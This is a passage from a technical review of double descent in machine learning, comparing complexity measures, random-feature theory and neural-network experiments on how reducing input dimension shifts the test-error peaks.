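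The complexity is 0 if all inputs have parallel feature vectors, because changing the prediction at one input then forces a proportional change at every other. It is 1 if the feature vectors are all at right angles, because the model can then adjust each prediction separately. For linear regression on d independent normal coordinates of equal variance, the complexity is 1 − 1/d, or 0.98 for 50 coordinates and 0.995 for 200, so reducing the input dimension lowers it.

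For neural networks, Allerbo and Schön use the gradient of the output with respect to the weights as the feature vector. This vector changes during training, so they average the complexity over training, giving more weight to steps that reduced the training loss more.

They repeated several of the 2019 experiments, using 10,000 training examples for forests and 1,000 for everything else, and added one on boosting.

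| Experiment | Number on the original axis | Second descent when plotted against the new measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features, MNIST | features | yes |
| Random forest, MNIST | leaves, then trees | yes |
| One-hidden-layer network, MNIST | hidden units | no |
| One-hidden-layer network, CIFAR cats and dogs | hidden units | no |
| Gradient boosting, CIFAR cats and dogs | tree depth | no |

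In the MNIST network experiment, the second descent began exactly where Belkin and colleagues' procedure switches from reused to random starting weights. The randomly started networks had more parameters than those before the switch but lower complexity. Allerbo and Schön conclude that this double descent may well be an artefact of the switch.

Other evidence suggests that the change of starting weights does not fully explain the peaks in networks. Belkin and colleagues still saw a peak when they used random starting weights throughout. Allerbo and Schön also used random starting weights, on CIFAR, and found double descent as the number of hidden units grew. It disappeared only when they plotted test error against their measure of complexity, because complexity eventually fell as the networks widened. They suggest that a large network can adapt to the data without becoming more complex than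 necessary.

They shrank the images to 8 by 8 pixels for both network experiments but, like Belkin and colleagues, did not train the same networks on full-size images for comparison.

For random forests, the two measures move in opposite directions. As trees are added, the effective count at new inputs falls, because averaging spreads the weight over more training labels. Feature-similarity complexity rises. In the simplest case, a forest of B trees has the complexity of one tree plus

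(1 − 1/B) × (1 − ρ) × V

where V measures how much a tree's similarity scores vary between pairs of inputs, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of different trees. Adding trees widens the range of functions a forest can represent and also makes the fitted function smoother. Both groups are right about what they measure, so whether forests really have a second descent depends on which of these one calls complexity.

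The new measure cannot locate the peak in linear regression, because it doesn't depend on n and the peak is at d = n. It is also about 0.98 both for inputs of exact rank 50 and for the earlier inputs with 50 strong directions and 150 weak ones, even though the error diverges at n = 50 in the first case and n = 200 in the second.

### Plotting against the size of the weights

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, measured model capacity by the norm of the weights instead of the parameter count. They derived formulas that link this norm to the test error of linear regression and random-feature models. Below the threshold, the curve is the classical U. Beyond it, the norm falls as the model grows, and the error falls with it, almost linearly when regularisation is weak. The curve therefore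 turns back towards smaller norms along a different path, instead of descending a second time to the right. In their random-feature simulations with n = 100, a model beyond the threshold had lower error than one below it with the same norm.

This resembles the result for effective parameters, where the peak becomes a turning point that joins two branches. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the norm is the best measure of capacity.

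### Counting the directions that the data determine

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, proposed a measure that also applies to deep networks. It uses the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. An eigenvalue λ of the Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves along one direction in the space of weights. The effective dimensionality is

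λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + λ₂/(λ₂ + z) + …

where z is a positive constant. This is the same kind of sum as Bach's degrees of freedom, applied to the curvature of the loss instead of the variance of the inputs. It counts the directions in which the data fix the weights.

Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-100. Among networks with a training loss below 0.1, effective dimensionality had a correlation of 0.94 with test loss and fell as the networks widened. They calculated it from the training data alone. The logarithm of the path norm did about as well, with correlations of 0.94 with test loss and 0.98 with test error. Maddox and colleagues prefer effective dimensionality because it comes with an explanation and depends less on experimental details.

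Effective dimensionality is informative only among networks that fit the training data almost equally well. In smaller networks, a higher value can just mean that the network has learned more.

Wilson (2025) explains double descent in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Up to the threshold, a growing network fits the data better by using the data to determine more of its weights. Beyond it, many settings of the weights fit perfectly. Flat solutions, where changing the weights barely changes the loss, take up a growing share of the space, so training is more likely to land on one, and they tend to be simpler. Wilson supports this with an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until the training loss was low. The resulting networks made predictions competitive with those of trained networks, although no training method had steered them towards simple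 solutions.

Wilson acknowledges that flatness depends on the model's parametrisation. Rescaling the weights can change the Hessian without changing any prediction, so one should compare flatness only between networks with the same parametrisation.

Curth and colleagues object that effective dimensionality cannot explain double descent in linear regression. As z shrinks to zero, it becomes the rank of the inputs, which stays at n once there are more parameters than samples. A small positive z doesn't solve this problem when the inputs all vary equally. With n = 200 and z = 1, the effective dimensionality is about 99 at d = 100, 186 at d = 200 and 199 at d = 400, so it keeps rising after the peak.

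Maddox and colleagues report a linear example in which it does fall, with 200 samples, 20 informative features and a growing number of pure noise features. Their result is hard to reconcile with the calculation unless the scaling of the Hessian changes with the number of features. The evidence for the measure is therefore better for deep networks than for the linear models where the cause of the peak is best understood.

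One can calculate a network's effective dimensionality only after training the network, and no formula gives the width at which effective dimensionality will be highest. But it can show which of several trained networks are close to the peak in test error without using test data.

### Double descent as a cost of using a single model

Cheng and Spiegel start from data compression. A model that gives the true label a probability q needs −log q units of code to record it, so test loss measured this way is an average code length. Universal compression studies the extra code needed when nobody knows which source produced the data. Cheng and Spiegel prove that the excess test loss of the best-fitting model is at most the sum of four terms:

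- the change in excess loss when the closest distribution the model can represent replaces the true one
- the smallest worst-case loss that any predictor can guarantee without knowing the right weights
- the extra cost of a particular Bayes predictor, which averages the predictions of all plausible weights
- the extra cost of using the single best-fitting model instead of that average

The second term never falls as the model class grows, so it cannot cause a second descent. The first is zero when the labels are completely random, because the network can represent the true distribution by giving every class the same probability. In the random-label experiment described earlier, ordinary networks had a much higher loss near the peak than the averaged predictor. Cheng and Spiegel prove that, with ideal sampling of the weights, the fourth term is at least as large as the expected difference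 between these losses, so the fourth term is the most likely cause of the peak.

They also calculated a small example exactly, with consistent results. They estimated class probabilities from 64 points on a line divided into more and more bins. With four or more bins, the first term was zero, the second rose steadily and the fourth had a peak.

They also repeated the random-forest experiment and again found a peak near the switch from adding leaves to adding trees. With random training labels, a different tree method that averages many sampled models had no such peak, and its loss stayed close to that of uniform guessing. Curth and colleagues criticise the axis used in this experiment. But the two accounts are compatible, because both attribute the second descent to the averaging of predictions that comes from adding trees to a forest.

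The bound does not predict where the peak falls. It could be far above the actual loss, and Cheng and Spiegel did not estimate the second and third terms for their networks or measure the fourth directly. They also give no formula for how any of the terms depends on n, on the number of parameters or on the input dimension, so the bound does not show whether shortening the inputs would move the peak.

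## Random-feature networks: one peak set by input dimension, another by parameter count

In plain linear regression, changing the input dimension also changes the number of parameters. The random-feature model, which Belkin and colleagues used on digits, lets the two vary separately, and one can calculate its test error when the numbers of samples, input coordinates and parameters are all large.

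### The model

In a random-feature network, hidden unit j has its own list θ_j of d frozen random weights. The unit computes the weighted sum of the input coordinates and applies an activation function φ, a fixed curve that is the same for every unit. The network's prediction is

f(x) = a₁ · φ(θ₁·x/√d) + … + a_P · φ(θ_P·x/√d)

Training fits only the output weights a₁, …, a_P, by least squares or ridge regression on the n by P matrix of features. The parameter count P therefore equals the width H, and the experimenter can choose it without changing the input dimension d.

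With a linear activation, φ(z) = z, the network is a random projection followed by least squares, so the peak stays at n = d no matter how far P exceeds d. With a nonlinear activation, a thousand units can produce a thousand linearly independent features from 20 input coordinates, and the network can fit up to P samples exactly.

### Two peaks in one curve

d'Ascoli and colleagues solved the model for inputs with d independent normal coordinates and for labels that are a weighted sum of the coordinates plus noise. The signal is 1, as in the earlier examples. Their main activation was tanh, an S-shaped curve that is almost straight near zero and levels off at −1 and 1.

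"Triple Descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting" maps the test error of random-feature networks over the number of training examples n and the number of parameters P. With noise variance σ² = 0.5, the error peaks only along the line n = P. With σ² = 5, it also peaks along n = d, where d is the input dimension. The paper calls the peak at n = d the linear peak and the one at n = P the nonlinear peak.

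A curve of test error against the number of training examples n shows triple descent if it has both peaks, although in most of the cases tested the error did not fall before the first peak. When n was fixed at 10 times the input dimension d and the parameter count P varied, the error had a single peak at P = n, except with a linear activation, where it fell throughout.

### The linear and nonlinear parts of the activation

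The ReLU activation returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the same as z/2 + |z|/2. For a normal z with variance 1, the two terms are uncorrelated, and each has a mean square of 1/4. The linear term therefore accounts for half of the mean square of the output. This share is the degree of linearity:

r_φ = (average slope of φ)² / (average of φ²)

It is 0 for the absolute value, 0.5 for ReLU, about 0.92 for tanh and 1 for a linear activation.

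When n, d and P are all large, the test error is the same as if the nonlinear part of every feature were independent random noise. With features scaled to a mean square of 1, one can replace the feature table by

√r_φ · XΘᵀ/√d + √(1 − r_φ) · W

where X holds the training inputs, Θ the random first-layer weights and W independent normal draws with variance 1. The first term has rank at most d, but the second can have rank up to P.

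The features of a tanh network with d = 100 and P = 1,000 have 100 strong directions, with an average variance of about 9.3, and 900 weak directions, with variance 0.08. The earlier linear regression with 50 strong and 150 weak directions had the same kind of covariance, and it could have one peak where n equals the number of strong directions and another where n equals the full rank. Here those peaks are at n = 100 and n = 1,000.

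Calculations by d'Ascoli and colleagues confirm this picture. The smallest squared singular value of the features reaches zero only at n = P, where the sum of the squared output weights peaks. It has no local minimum at n = d, but the lower edge of the linear part of the spectrum does, and the weights of the linear part of the fitted function are largest there.

### Label noise and the choice of activation

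The linear peak consists entirely of variance from label noise. In the example with d = 100 and P = 1,000, when σ² = 5, the error at n = 50, 100 and 200 is about 3.8, 7.0 and 5.0. When σ² = 0.5, the error at the same values of n is about 0.87, 0.85 and 0.53, with no peak at n = d.

The nonlinear peak occurs even without label noise. d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute it to the random draw of the first layer. The frozen features cannot represent the true relationship exactly, and the part they miss acts like noise in the labels. In the example, the features miss only about 1 per cent of the signal, but without label noise (σ² = 0) the error still rises from about 0.02 at n = 500 to 0.10 at n = 900 and diverges at n = 1,000.

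A more curved activation weakens the linear peak. In a very wide network, the nonlinear part acts on the linear part like a ridge penalty of about d(1 − r_φ)/r_φ on the original inputs, provided the activation's average output is zero. With d = 100, this penalty is about 9 for tanh. Subtracting ReLU's average output raises its degree of linearity to 0.73 and gives a penalty of about 36. At n = d and σ² = 5, the error is about 6.4 for tanh and 2.5 for the shifted ReLU. In calculations by d'Ascoli and colleagues, the linear peak was visible only with strong noise and a degree of linearity above 0.8.

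Curvature has the opposite effect on the nonlinear peak at n = P, raising it by making the predictions depend more on the random first layer.

An activation function's degree of linearity can also depend on the scale of the inputs. Small inputs keep tanh in its nearly linear range, so dropping coordinates without rescaling the rest may strengthen the linear peak as well as move it. Input scale doesn't change ReLU's degree of linearity, because ReLU has the same shape at every scale.

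### Regularisation and averaging

d'Ascoli and colleagues used ReLU networks with P = 100d to test two common remedies, a larger ridge penalty and averaging the predictions of ten networks with different random first layers. Both lowered the nonlinear peak but barely changed the linear one.

In the tanh example, the 900 weak directions have a total variance of 900 × 0.08 = 72, so they already act as a ridge penalty of about 72 on the strong directions. Adding an explicit penalty of 10 therefore lowers the error at n = 100 only from 7.0 to 6.4. At n = 1,000, nothing similar regularizes the weak directions, and the same explicit penalty cuts the error from infinity to about 5.6.

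The ridge penalties that suppress the nonlinear peak are too small to affect the linear one, but a larger penalty might still remove it. With σ² = 5, the best penalty for the strong directions is several thousand in these units, far above 72 or 82. Averaging does not help with the linear peak because all ten networks train on the same noisy labels.

### Reducing the inputs from 100 coordinates to 20

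The theory predicts that lowering d moves the linear peak but, if P stays fixed, not the nonlinear peak. Suppose a fixed reduction shortens the inputs from 100 coordinates to 20, keeps all the signal and leaves each coordinate with variance 1. The table gives the approximate excess risk of a tanh network with P = 1,000, σ² = 5 and no ridge penalty, based on the linear-plus-noise features. The values for d = 20 are rougher because the theory assumes a large d.

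| Samples n | d = 100 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | infinite | infinite |
| 2,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Reducing the input dimension moves the first peak from about 100 samples to about 20 and leaves the second at 1,000. It cuts the error by three quarters at n = 100, more than triples it at n = 20 and makes no difference at n = 2,000. With noise this strong, every entry is worse than always predicting zero, which has an excess risk of 1.

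The rank of the features' linear part cannot exceed the rank of the inputs, so deleting redundant coordinates should leave both peaks in place. PCA fitted to the training inputs should remove the linear peak, as it does in linear regression. It cannot remove the nonlinear peak, because the curved activation creates new weak directions after the reduction. d'Ascoli and colleagues tested neither reduction.

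*Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* supports the prediction for the second peak. Its formula for networks with a random first layer has a singularity where the number of samples equals the width, whatever the activation function and the data. A network with a linear activation and more units than input coordinates must be an exception, because its features have rank d.

### Further peaks when samples far outnumber coordinates

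The calculations so far assume that n, d and P are of comparable size. With many more samples than coordinates, the network also starts to learn nonlinear relationships, and further peaks can appear. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz, 2024) derives the test error when n and P grow like powers of d, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

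A random-feature network is limited by whichever is smaller, the number of training samples n or the number of features P. If n is much smaller than P, the test error is the same as with infinitely many features. If n is much larger than P, it is the same as with infinitely many samples. The error peaks at n = P, and this peak diverges as the ridge penalty shrinks to zero.

Smaller peaks can appear below n = P, near n = d²/2, n = d³/6 and so on. These are roughly the numbers of independent quadratic and cubic terms in d coordinates. The linear peak at n = d is the first in this series. The later peaks are finite, and whether they are visible depends on the noise and on the regularising effect of the higher-order terms.

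These extra peaks complicate the prediction for reduced inputs. With P = 1,000 and d = 100, the quadratic peak would be near 5,000 samples, beyond the range where it can occur. With d = 20 it would be near 200 samples, so a ReLU network could gain a small peak there. The tanh network in the table should not, because tanh is an odd function and has no quadratic part.

### Fewer strong directions at full rank

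The inputs in the table lose 80 coordinates entirely. *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) shows that lowering the effective rank while keeping all the coordinates has a different effect in kernel regression, the infinite-width limit of a random-feature network. This limit has no peak at n = P, but the peaks near n = d, n = d² and so on remain.

The variance of the inputs along the jth direction is proportional to 1/j^α. When α is between 0 and 1, the variance part of the error still peaks at sample sizes proportional to d, d² and so on. As α grows, these peaks flatten and shift to somewhat smaller sample sizes. When α exceeds 1, the variance part of the error no longer depends on the number of samples, and without a ridge penalty it stays constant.

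With d = 100 and α = 0.5, for example, the effective rank is about 19, close to the 20 coordinates of the reduced inputs above. Rizzi and colleagues would predict a lower variance peak at a sample size still set by d = 100, whereas keeping only 20 equally strong coordinates moves the peak to about n = 20 without flattening it much. This matches linear regression, where weak directions dampen the peak where n equals the number of strong directions but do not lower the rank. The proofs by Rizzi and colleagues cover normal inputs and finite-degree polynomial kernels.

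### The peak over width with unequal inputs

Dabo and Bigot (2026), in *High-dimensional ridge regression with random features for non-identically distributed data*, derived the test error of random-feature networks when the variance of each input coordinate can differ between samples. They simulated normally distributed inputs in ten classes, taking each class's variances from the pixels of one MNIST digit. The labels were a weighted sum of the coordinates plus noise.

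In the main comparison, they used n = 100 samples with d = 50 coordinates and a small ridge penalty, and varied the width. The position of the peak depended on the activation function:

| Activation | Peak over width |
|---|---|
| linear | at H = d = 50 |
| tanh(z/4), nearly linear | at H = d = 50 |
| ReLU | at H = n = 100 |
| absolute value | at H = n = 100 |

They then used tanh(cz) with values of c from 0.25 to 4. When c was large, so that the activation bent sharply, the test error had a pronounced peak near H = n. As c decreased, the peak shifted towards H = d. If this pattern holds at other input dimensions, reducing d would move the peak to a smaller width for a nearly linear activation and leave it in place for a strongly curved one.

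With a cubic activation, φ(z) = z³, the peak was near H = n for 784 coordinates and 300 samples, and also for 200 coordinates and 100 samples, which supports the second half of this prediction. The first half is less certain, because d'Ascoli and colleagues found no peak as width varied for a linear activation when n was 10d. The main comparison here has only two samples per coordinate, which makes the error from label noise larger, so the peak at H = d may depend on having few samples.

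Dabo and Bigot also show that an activation without a linear part, which removes the linear peak completely, prevents the network from learning a linear relationship. The predicted error is the error of always predicting zero, plus a positive term from fitting the labels with features unrelated to them.

The proofs cover only odd polynomial activations, such as z³, though the formulas closely matched simulations for tanh, ReLU and the absolute value. The coordinates of the simulated inputs are independent within each class, so they lack the correlations between neighbouring pixels that real images have.

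### Networks that train every layer

d'Ascoli and colleagues tested whether the two peaks also appear when the first layer is not frozen. They trained networks with three layers of weights on normal inputs with d = 196, using 1,000 steps of gradient descent. The labels came from another network of the same depth with random weights, plus noise at σ² = 5. The map of test error again had one line at n = d and one at n = P, where P now counts all the weights.

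Other features of the theory also carried over. The linear peak was much weaker with ReLU than with tanh, and weight decay or averaging ten networks lowered the nonlinear peak far more than the linear one. The linear peak appeared early in training and the nonlinear peak only late, because the nonlinear peak comes from directions with almost no variation, which gradient descent takes longest to fit. Early stopping should therefore suppress the nonlinear peak more easily than the linear one.

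When d'Ascoli and colleagues froze the first layer and trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, test error still peaked where the number of training examples n equalled the input dimension d = 100 and where it equalled the parameter count P. When they trained all the layers on CIFAR-10 photographs with strong label noise, there was no clear peak at n = d. The error was high over a wide range of n below d, and the tanh networks had two separate peaks, at about 3 per cent and 1 per cent of d. d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute this to image data varying more in some directions than in others. They cite a linear regression by Nakkiran and colleagues with 15 strong and 15 weak input directions, where the error peaked at n = 15 and n = 30.

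On photographs, the nonlinear peak moved to larger n as training continued, and its position grew less than proportionally with P. One possible reason is that real images follow a rule, so new examples become easier to fit once the network has learned the rule.

### What the frozen first layer leaves out

The random-feature model approximates a trained network well only if the weights hardly move from their starting values (lazy training). It cannot represent a network that learns which input directions matter. Such a network might ignore weak or irrelevant coordinates on its own, and removing them beforehand would then change less than the theory predicts.

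Freezing the first layer also makes P independent of d. In a fully trained network, reducing d at a fixed width lowers P, so on the sample axis the nonlinear peak would move left along with the linear one.

Adlam and Pennington studied an intermediate case, a two-layer network in which both layers train but the weights barely move. According to d'Ascoli and colleagues, the feature table then has a block of H features from the second layer and a block of dH features from the first. Test error can peak once for each block as the number of parameters grows. If each peak occurs where its block has about as many features as there are samples, reducing d would move the first-layer peak, at H ≈ n/d, to wider networks and leave the second-layer peak at H ≈ n.

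## Neural networks trained on images reduced to a few components

The random-feature theory predicts that a peak set by the number of parameters should remain when the inputs are reduced to fewer dimensions. A group of physicists ran the closest experiments on networks in which every layer is trained. They were studying the point at which a network can just fit its training data, and they reduced each image to 10 numbers to make that point easier to reach.

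### Telling odd digits from even ones with 10 numbers

In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (2019), Spigler, Geiger and colleagues trained networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They ran PCA on the whole MNIST collection and gave the networks each image's first 10 components instead of its 784 pixels. The networks had five hidden layers of equal width H, ReLU activations and one output, whose sign gave the prediction. The training sets had n = 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 images, and H ranged from 1 to 3,000.

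The researchers used a squared hinge loss. With labels of +1 and −1, an image adds nothing to this loss when its label times the network's output is at least 1. Otherwise it adds half the square of the shortfall. The loss can therefore reach exactly zero, and training then stops. P* is the smallest number of parameters at which the loss reaches zero. The researchers found it by starting with a wide network and narrowing it until it could no longer fit the data in a fixed number of training steps.

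As the networks grew, test error fell, rose to a sharp peak at P*, and then fell slowly. When the researchers divided each parameter count by P* for its sample size, the peaks for all three sample sizes lined up. With early stopping at each network's lowest test error, the curve had no peak, and it was furthest below the curve of final test error near P*. Networks with two hidden layers showed the same overall pattern.

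PCA on the training inputs removes the peak in linear regression, but a peak remains in these neural networks, as the random-feature model predicts. That model also has a peak at n = d, which would be at 10 samples here, far below the range of these experiments.

### Why the researchers shrank the images

A network with k inputs, five hidden layers of width H and one output has 4H² + (k + 1)H weights. This gives 3,930 weights with 10 inputs and a width of 30, and about as many with 784 inputs and a width of 5. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (Geiger, Petrini and Wyart, 2020) notes that without the reduction the threshold would be at a width of only a few units, which leads to new effects. One of these is probably a bottleneck, because all the information about an image would have to pass through a few numbers.

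Experiments can also easily miss such a peak. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) reports an MNIST experiment on networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 10,000 units. Ten units or fewer were enough to fit every training set exactly, so the curves showed only the fall in test error beyond the threshold.

### The jamming analogy

The physicists based their account of the threshold on the study of packed grains. In a box of soft particles, a pair adds energy only if the two overlap. At low density, the particles can move until none overlap and the energy is zero. Above a critical density they jam, and some overlaps remain. The network's parameters correspond to the particles' positions, each training image to a pair of particles, the training loss to the energy, and n/P to the density. Fitting an image corresponds to separating a pair. The analogy predicts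 that when a network becomes slightly too small, the number of images it fails to fit jumps from zero to a sizeable fraction of P. In simulations, this fraction was about 0.75 for random data and 0.5 for digits. Because both values are below one, the networks behave like ellipses, which jam with fewer than one contact per degree of freedom, whereas round particles jam with exactly one.

The analogy also gives an upper limit on P*. A network can get stuck at a positive loss only if enough unfitted images hold its parameters in place. For ReLU networks, Spigler and colleagues estimate that this takes at least one unfitted image for every four parameters, so a network with more than 4n parameters should not get stuck on n images. This limit does not depend on the input dimension. The argument is not a full proof, and it assumes that every parameter affects the network's output. Spigler and colleagues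 checked this assumption for digits with 10 components. The only exception was one parameter per hidden unit, because doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones does not change the output.

### How many parameters it takes to fit digits and random data

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, measured how P* grows with n for digits and for random data. The random data were points on a sphere in d dimensions with random labels of +1 or −1.

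For random data, P* grew in proportion to n. In networks with about 8,000 parameters, the transition came at 2.8 to 2.9 samples per parameter, so P* was about 0.35n. Neither the depth of the network nor the input dimension made much difference. The better evidence for this comes from the runs with the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, which covered several input dimensions and depths. In the runs with the hinge loss, the input dimension always equalled the width, so their effects can't be separated.

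This is direct evidence that the threshold depends on the number of parameters, not the number of inputs. The experiments can't show a peak in test error, though, because no network can predict random labels.

Digits needed fewer parameters than random data, and P* grew more slowly than n. The researchers could not tell whether P* would keep growing or level off. The runs that showed the jump for digits used a network with 3,900 parameters and between 31,000 and 68,000 images. At the rate for random data, a network of that size could fit only about 11,000. This is probably because the labels of digits follow a rule, so a network that has learned the rule fits most new images without more parameters.

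The threshold P* also depends on training time. With few training steps and many random samples, even large networks made errors, and no threshold appeared. With more steps, P* became closer to linear in n.

### Later runs with 10 and 30 components

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues repeated the digit experiment in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019), using 10,000 images, 10 components and 20 random starts for each network size. Test error again peaked at the threshold.

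They attribute the peak to the size of the network's output. Just above P*, a network can fit every image, but only by a margin that is tiny compared with its typical output. The hinge loss requires a margin of 1, so training scales the output up. They argue that the output grows like 1/(P − P*), which agrees with their measurements. By this rule, a network 1 per cent above P* has ten times the output of one 10 per cent above it.

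Networks with different random starting weights differ more as their outputs grow. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks made the test error nearly flat beyond the threshold, so most of the second descent is a fall in the variance caused by the random starting weights. For single networks this fall is slow. The fitted curve gives a test error of about 6.6 per cent at 100,000 parameters, 5.9 per cent at a million and 5.4 per cent for an infinitely large network.

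In another run, they kept 30 components and trained networks with 16,000 parameters on 10,000 images. The error approached about 2.1 per cent as they averaged more networks. With 10 components, the error approached 5.4 per cent as the networks grew, and averaging had brought it close to that limit. The gap between the two figures therefore probably comes mostly from information about the digits in components 11 to 30. They ran the 30-component networks at only one size, so the comparison shows how much accuracy the reduction loses but not whether it moved the peak.

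*A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* adds a second data set. It reports results for networks with two hidden layers trained on 5,000 images, using 10 components for digits and 30 for CIFAR-10 photographs sorted into two groups. Test error peaked at the threshold for both data sets. The paper also varied the scale of the network's output at the start of training, which determines how far the weights move from their starting values. The peak appeared whether the weights moved a little or a lot, and averaging the networks removed it.

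The scaling study also includes convolutional networks trained on full-size CIFAR-10 photographs. The threshold was at 24 to 28 channels per layer, where a channel is one set of features computed across the image. Single networks with 40 to 64 channels, somewhat above the threshold, classified 67 to 72 per cent of the test images correctly, while averages of 20 networks reached about 80.5 per cent. The parameter count of a convolutional layer doesn't depend on the image's size, so shrinking the photographs would probably move the peak over width much less than in a fully connected network.

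### Images of 49 pixels

Singh and colleagues reduced images by downsampling, a fixed reduction. They shrank MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 7 by 7 (49 inputs) and CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 by 32 pixels to 4 by 4 in three colours (48 inputs). They then trained networks with one hidden layer on n = 40 images, using squared error and K = 10 output classes. Test loss peaked near nK = 400 parameters on both data sets.

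With 49 inputs, 400 parameters correspond to a width between 6 and 7. With 784 inputs, a network with a single hidden unit already has 805 parameters. The peak therefore exists for the small images, but even the smallest network of this type would be too large to reach it on the original ones.

They explain the peak with the Hessian of the training loss, which also underlies effective dimensionality. Their lower bound on test loss is inversely proportional to the Hessian's smallest nonzero eigenvalue. The number of parameters determines the Hessian's rank below the threshold, and the number of samples determines it above. At the threshold, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue falls towards zero, much as the smallest singular value does in linear regression. In the networks they trained, this eigenvalue fell towards zero close to the peak in test loss.

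In this account, the number of inputs matters only because it affects the number of parameters and the rank. The experiments are consistent with this, but 48 and 49 inputs are too similar to test it. Singh and colleagues used such small images and networks because computing every eigenvalue of the Hessian takes time proportional to P³.

The loss function also affects the threshold. For cross-entropy, they found the peak near P = n instead of P = nK.

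### The same peak on different axes

Suppose that reducing the inputs leaves the threshold at the same number of parameters. In the digit experiment of Belkin and colleagues, with 4,000 images and ten classes, the threshold was at about 40,000 parameters. A network with one hidden layer and k inputs has (k + 11)H + 10 parameters, so the peak is at

H = 39,990/(k + 11)

The table also gives the number of samples at the peak for a network with H fixed at 50, where the peak is at n = P/10.

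| Inputs per image k | Width at the peak, n = 4,000 | Samples at the peak, H = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 50 | 3,976 |
| 196 | 193 | 1,036 |
| 49 | 667 | 301 |
| 30 | 975 | 206 |
| 10 | 1,904 | 106 |

Reducing the images from 784 inputs to 10 moves the test error peak from a width of 50 to about 1,900, but the peak stays at 40,000 parameters. As the number of training images varies, the peak appears at about 100 images instead of about 4,000.

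Reducing the inputs can also move a network of fixed width back into the peak. With 784 inputs, a network of width 1,000 has about 795,000 parameters, roughly 20 times the threshold. With 29 inputs it has about 40,000, which puts it at the peak. With 10 inputs it has about 21,000, too few to fit the data. Reducing the images to speed up training, without widening the network, could therefore increase the test error even if the discarded components contained no information about the labels.

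The ratio between the two widths, 1,904/50 or about 38, depends very little on the threshold. If the threshold were at P = n = 4,000, as it might be for cross-entropy, the widths would be about 5 and 190. Depth affects the ratio more. In a network with five hidden layers and one output, most of the weights connect hidden layers to each other, so the number of inputs has less effect on the width. Reaching 40,000 weights takes a width of about 42 with 784 inputs and about 99 with 10 inputs.

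### When the threshold itself moves

The calculation assumes that a reduction doesn't change how many parameters the network needs to fit the data. This can fail in two ways.

The discarded inputs may not have varied between images. The weights on a pixel that is black in every image have no effect on the output, so they don't help the network fit the data. Removing such pixels lowers the parameter count but doesn't change which functions the network can represent on these images. The peak then stays at the same width and moves to a smaller number of parameters, the reverse of the pattern in the table. Removing inputs that are combinations of other inputs has the same effect, as in the linear regression with redundant features.

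The discarded components may also have carried information about the labels. For example, when digits are labeled even or odd, a handwritten 4 and a handwritten 9 can look alike but have opposite labels. If the 15th component separates them, reducing the images to 10 components puts them almost in the same place. One of the two labels then acts like noise, and the network needs a sharp bend in its output to fit both. If two images with different labels become identical, no network can fit both labels and the threshold disappears.

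In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, label noise moved the peak towards larger models. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* reports a related pattern, in which networks needed fewer parameters to fit the data in settings where the averaged network had a lower test error. The paper interprets this to mean that a rule that is easier to learn takes fewer parameters to fit.

The random-data experiments suggest how large this effect could be. If a reduction destroyed all the information about the labels, the labels would be random relative to the inputs. The threshold P* for 31,000 images would then be about 10,900, which is at least about 2.8 times the threshold for digits with 10 components (at most about 3,900). Losing only part of the information would presumably raise the threshold by less.

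Reducing the input dimension moves the peak to larger widths, both because the inputs lose information and because each hidden unit has fewer weights. If the lost information doubled the threshold in the one-hidden-layer example, the peak for 10 inputs would be at a width of about 3,800 instead of 1,900. Plotting test error only against width cannot separate the two effects.

### What a clean test would require

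None of these image experiments changes the number of inputs while holding everything else constant. Theory does not settle the question either. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that researchers can describe the peak rigorously in linear regression, random-feature models and kernel methods but lack a complete theory for nonlinear deep networks.

*Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) came close to the right design for this question, but it counted linear regions, the pieces of input space on which a ReLU network is linear, and did not look for a peak in test error. The researchers placed a circle in a high-dimensional space, using two random perpendicular directions, and trained networks to predict a wave along it. They increased the number of input coordinates in steps of 5 while keeping the data at rank 2 and the rest of the network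 the same. The number of linear regions along the circle depended on the number of hidden units and hardly changed with the number of input coordinates. This fits the expectation that coordinates without new variation don't change what a network can fit.

A clean test would need three comparisons, each with a full sweep of widths.

The first comparison would change only the number of coordinates. One could rotate the 10 components of each image into a space of 784 coordinates, so that d is 784 and r is still 10. The first layer's weights affect the predictions only through their components along the 10 directions in which the data vary. With plain gradient descent, those components receive the same updates as if the network had 10 inputs. If they also start from the same values, the 10-input and 784-input networks make identical predictions throughout training. The peak then stays at a width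 of about 1,900, but the raw parameter count there rises from 40,000 to about 1.5 million. This comparison mainly checks the set-up. It could come out differently with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, because Adam's updates depend on how the inputs are rotated.

A second experiment would change the number of components but keep the information about the labels constant. The experimenter could train a network on the first 10 components and use its predictions as the labels for all images, changing a fixed share of the labels at random to make the peak visible. New networks would then train on the first 10, 30, 100 or 300 components, all of which include everything the labelling rule depends on. If the threshold follows the parameter count, the peak should stay at the same parameter count and shift in width as the formula predicts. If the peak moves to a different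 parameter count, the number of input components has an effect beyond its contribution to the parameter count.

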